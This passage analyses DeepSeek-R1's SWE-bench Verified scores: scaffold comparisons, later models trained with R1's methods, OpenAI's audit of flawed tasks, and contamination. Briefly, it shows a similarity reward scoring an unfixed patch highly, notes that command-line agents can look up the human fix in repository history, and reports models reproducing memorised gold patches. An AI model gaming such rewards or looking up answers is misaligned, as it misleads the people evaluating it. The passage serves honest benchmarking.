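In an outside test, the gap between V3 and R1 was much smaller. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) ran nine models in the same simplified version of Agentless. Its 500 Python tasks are almost certainly SWE-bench Verified, since they split by difficulty in exactly the same way. The simplified version gives the model whole files instead of skeletons and drops the final selection by tests and a vote.

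| Model | Published score | Simplified Agentless |
|---|---|---|
| o1-1217 | 48.9% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 50.8% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | 42.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 41.0% |

Here R1 resolved only six more tasks than V3 and 30 fewer than o1. A gap of 30 tasks out of 500 is borderline statistically significant.

The missing selection stage could explain much of R1's drop. The score for o1 hardly moved, as one would expect if OpenAI had graded o1's patches without selection. In that case, the published tie compared R1 with patch selection to o1 without it. But this doesn't explain why V3 lost only one point, and the switch to whole files may have suited some models better than others.

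### What other developers did with R1 and its methods

DeepSeek had said that slow tests kept it from using much RL on software engineering. Soon afterward, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model without the tests in *SWE-RL*. They trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, on bug fixes from GitHub, using GRPO with the same number of problems and answers per step as DeepSeek. Instead of running each patch, they rewarded it from 0 to 1 for how closely its text matched the gold patch, or gave it -1 if the answer had the wrong format.

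The Django username bug shows the strength and the weakness of this reward. Applied to the repaired line alone, the Python function that Wei and colleagues used gives these values:

| New line | Fixes the bug? | Similarity to the gold line |
|---|---|---|
| `regex = r'^[\w.@+-]+\Z'` | Yes | 1.00 |
| `regex = r'\A[\w.@+-]+\Z'` | Yes | 0.94 |
| `regex = r'\A[\w.@+-]+$'` | No | 0.87 |

The second line works as well as the gold one but scores slightly lower. The third leaves the hole open and still scores 0.87. But the comparison takes almost no time and gives partial credit. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, the average reward stayed close to zero and the model learned less.

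The first test measured repair alone, giving the model the right files and one attempt. The original Llama resolved 5.4% of the tasks, mainly because only 12.2% of its edits had a valid format. The model resolved 29.6% with ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples and 34.8% with RL. RL therefore beat fine-tuning by about 5 points, much less than its 29-point gain over the original Llama.

Wei and colleagues also tested the RL model in a full pipeline called Agentless Mini. It scored 41.0%, just below V3, with 500 patches generated per task, and 33.6% with 20.

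Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA also used the output of R1's successor, R1-0528, to train smaller models, which the MIT License allows. They had R1-0528 work through public collections of software bugs, checked its answers, and kept about 127,000 examples of repairing code, 92,000 of finding the right files and 31,000 of writing tests. They left out every repository in the benchmark to avoid training on it.

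Their 14-billion-parameter model, Nemotron-Cascade, scored 34.5% after fine-tuning and 43.1% after several rounds of RL. The last round, on software repair, added 3.5 points. For this round, they too used a reward that didn't require running the code. Qwen3-14B, Alibaba's own model built on the same base, scored 27.4%.

Its 53.8% with extra candidates and patch selection is the fairer comparison with R1's 49.2%, because R1 also had a selection stage. By December 2025, a model with about one-fiftieth of R1's parameters had matched R1's score in a similar scaffold.

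R1 lost its lead even sooner in agent scaffolds. *Skywork-SWE* (2025) lists results in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, where R1 scored 34.0%, V3 32.4% and the March 2025 update of V3 38.8%. Skywork-SWE-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for such tasks, scored 38.0%.

*Multi-SWE-bench* also tested models in two agent scaffolds, and the results varied widely between them. R1 beat o1 in a version of OpenHands, 26.0% to 16.0%, but scored only 2.0% in a version of SWE-agent, where o1 scored 28.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat R1 in both.

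### From 49% to 96%

Later DeepSeek models came much closer to the leading closed models in agent scaffolds. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (December 2025) reports 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified in DeepSeek's own agent framework, against 77.2% for the best of three closed models. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a newer version of the command-line test, V3.2 scored 46.4%, behind one of the closed models (54.2%) but ahead of the other two (42.8% and 35.2%).

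Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, runs every model on its SWE-bench leaderboard in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal command-line scaffold. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first with 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro was second with 96.4%, a difference of three tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.10 per task and Claude Opus 5 cost $1.29. DeepSeek V3.2 had scored 67.6% in the same scaffold.

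The progress is clearest on the 45 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take an engineer more than an hour. R1 resolved three of them in the simplified Agentless scaffold, and o1 resolved four. V4 Pro resolved all 45. The scaffolds differ, so the model alone doesn't account for the whole change, but the great majority of the tasks R1 resolved were small fixes.

Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum. Closed models still generally do better than open ones in its results, though the top scores can no longer measure the difference.

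### What the tests get wrong

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%).

That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model had trouble with. But 82 tasks are still 16% of all 500. Epoch AI's SWE-bench page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

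The most common flaw, found in 49 tasks, was tests that required one particular implementation. In pylint-4551, for example, a user asked for a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes to include type hints, the labels programmers add to show what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the hidden tests import by name but the user's issue never mentions. A model could add type hints to the diagrams correctly and still fail, because the tests would crash before checking any diagrams.

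In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One SymPy pull request fixed three faults, but the task description covers only one. A model that fixes only the described fault fails the tests for the other two.

OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it wasn't designed to find overly lenient tests, such as ones that would accept a fix to only one of Django's two username validators.

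The audit also makes the scores of late 2026 look odd. OpenAI judged the 82 flawed tasks extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. Unless Vals AI used corrected tests, Claude Opus 5 must have passed at least 67 of them, because it failed only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed 18, so it must have passed at least 64. Stronger models may be better at guessing unstated requirements from a project's conventions, but they may also have been exposed to the answers.

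### Did R1 know the answers?

OpenAI found strong evidence of contamination in newer models. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, django-14725, requires an `edit_only` parameter that the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test whether GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized the tasks, with up to 15 turns of questioning for every task. All three reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended the SWE-bench Pro benchmark, where the same method found fewer and milder cases.

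OpenAI didn't test R1 for contamination, so the evidence about it is indirect. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a filter that removed any web page or GitHub file sharing a sequence of ten words with a test question or its reference solution. The filter removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. DeepSeek acknowledges that it doesn't detect paraphrases and that benchmarks released before 2024 may be contaminated. SWE-bench came out in 2023, and R1's base model has training data up to July 2024.

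The `edit_only` case shows why paraphrases matter for software. A model trained on release notes that name the new parameter doesn't need a copy of the patch, and those notes may not share ten consecutive words with the issue or the code. The repaired Django line is too short for a ten-word match. The filter would catch copies of that file only if DeepSeek also matched the unchanged lines around the fix, and DeepSeek doesn't say whether it did.

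It is also unclear whether any of DeepSeek's 8,000 bug-fixing problems for RL came from SWE-bench's repositories. Wei and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, excluded all of those repositories from their repair data, but DeepSeek doesn't mention doing so when it describes its filtering. Even excluding them doesn't fully prevent overlap, because the Llama and Qwen base models may already have been trained on the same code.

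R1 was tested in Agentless, where it couldn't run commands, so it had no way to look up the human fix in the repository's later history. Later agents with a command line can sometimes do this, which is why Epoch AI deletes that history and blocks network access.

Tasks in other programming languages offer a partial check. *Multi-SWE-bench* has 1,632 tasks in seven languages. It came out after R1, so R1 can't have trained on the benchmark itself, though it may have seen the original fixes, which were public. In the simplified Agentless, R1 resolved 96 of these tasks (5.9%), o1 resolved 103 (6.3%) and V3 resolved 77 (4.7%).

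R1 and o1 again had similar scores, though a real difference would be hard to see when both are so low. Contamination is only one possible reason for the large fall from 42.2% in Python. The new tasks include many larger fixes, and Agentless was designed for Python. But even among tasks that reviewers thought would take 15 minutes or less, R1 resolved 7.8% in Go, compared with 58.8% in Python. Its score on SWE-bench Verified is weak evidence of how often it could repair software in general.

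### Why a comparison survives better than a score

Faulty tests distort a model's score more than they distort its lead over another model. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible and both R1 and o1 failed them, removing those tasks would raise R1's score from 49.2% to 58.9% and o1's from 48.9% to 58.5%. Each score would rise by almost 10 points, but the gap between them would stay below half a point.

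Contamination cancels out only if it helped both models equally, and DeepSeek and OpenAI trained on different data. If R1 had passed ten tasks only because it had memorized the fixes, and o1 had no such help, R1 would have gained 2 points, several times its published lead.

The comparison between R1 and V3 is safer because both were trained from the same base model. Anything that model had memorised was available to both, so it can't easily explain R1's 7.2-point lead. R1's additional training on GitHub bug fixes could still have given it an advantage.
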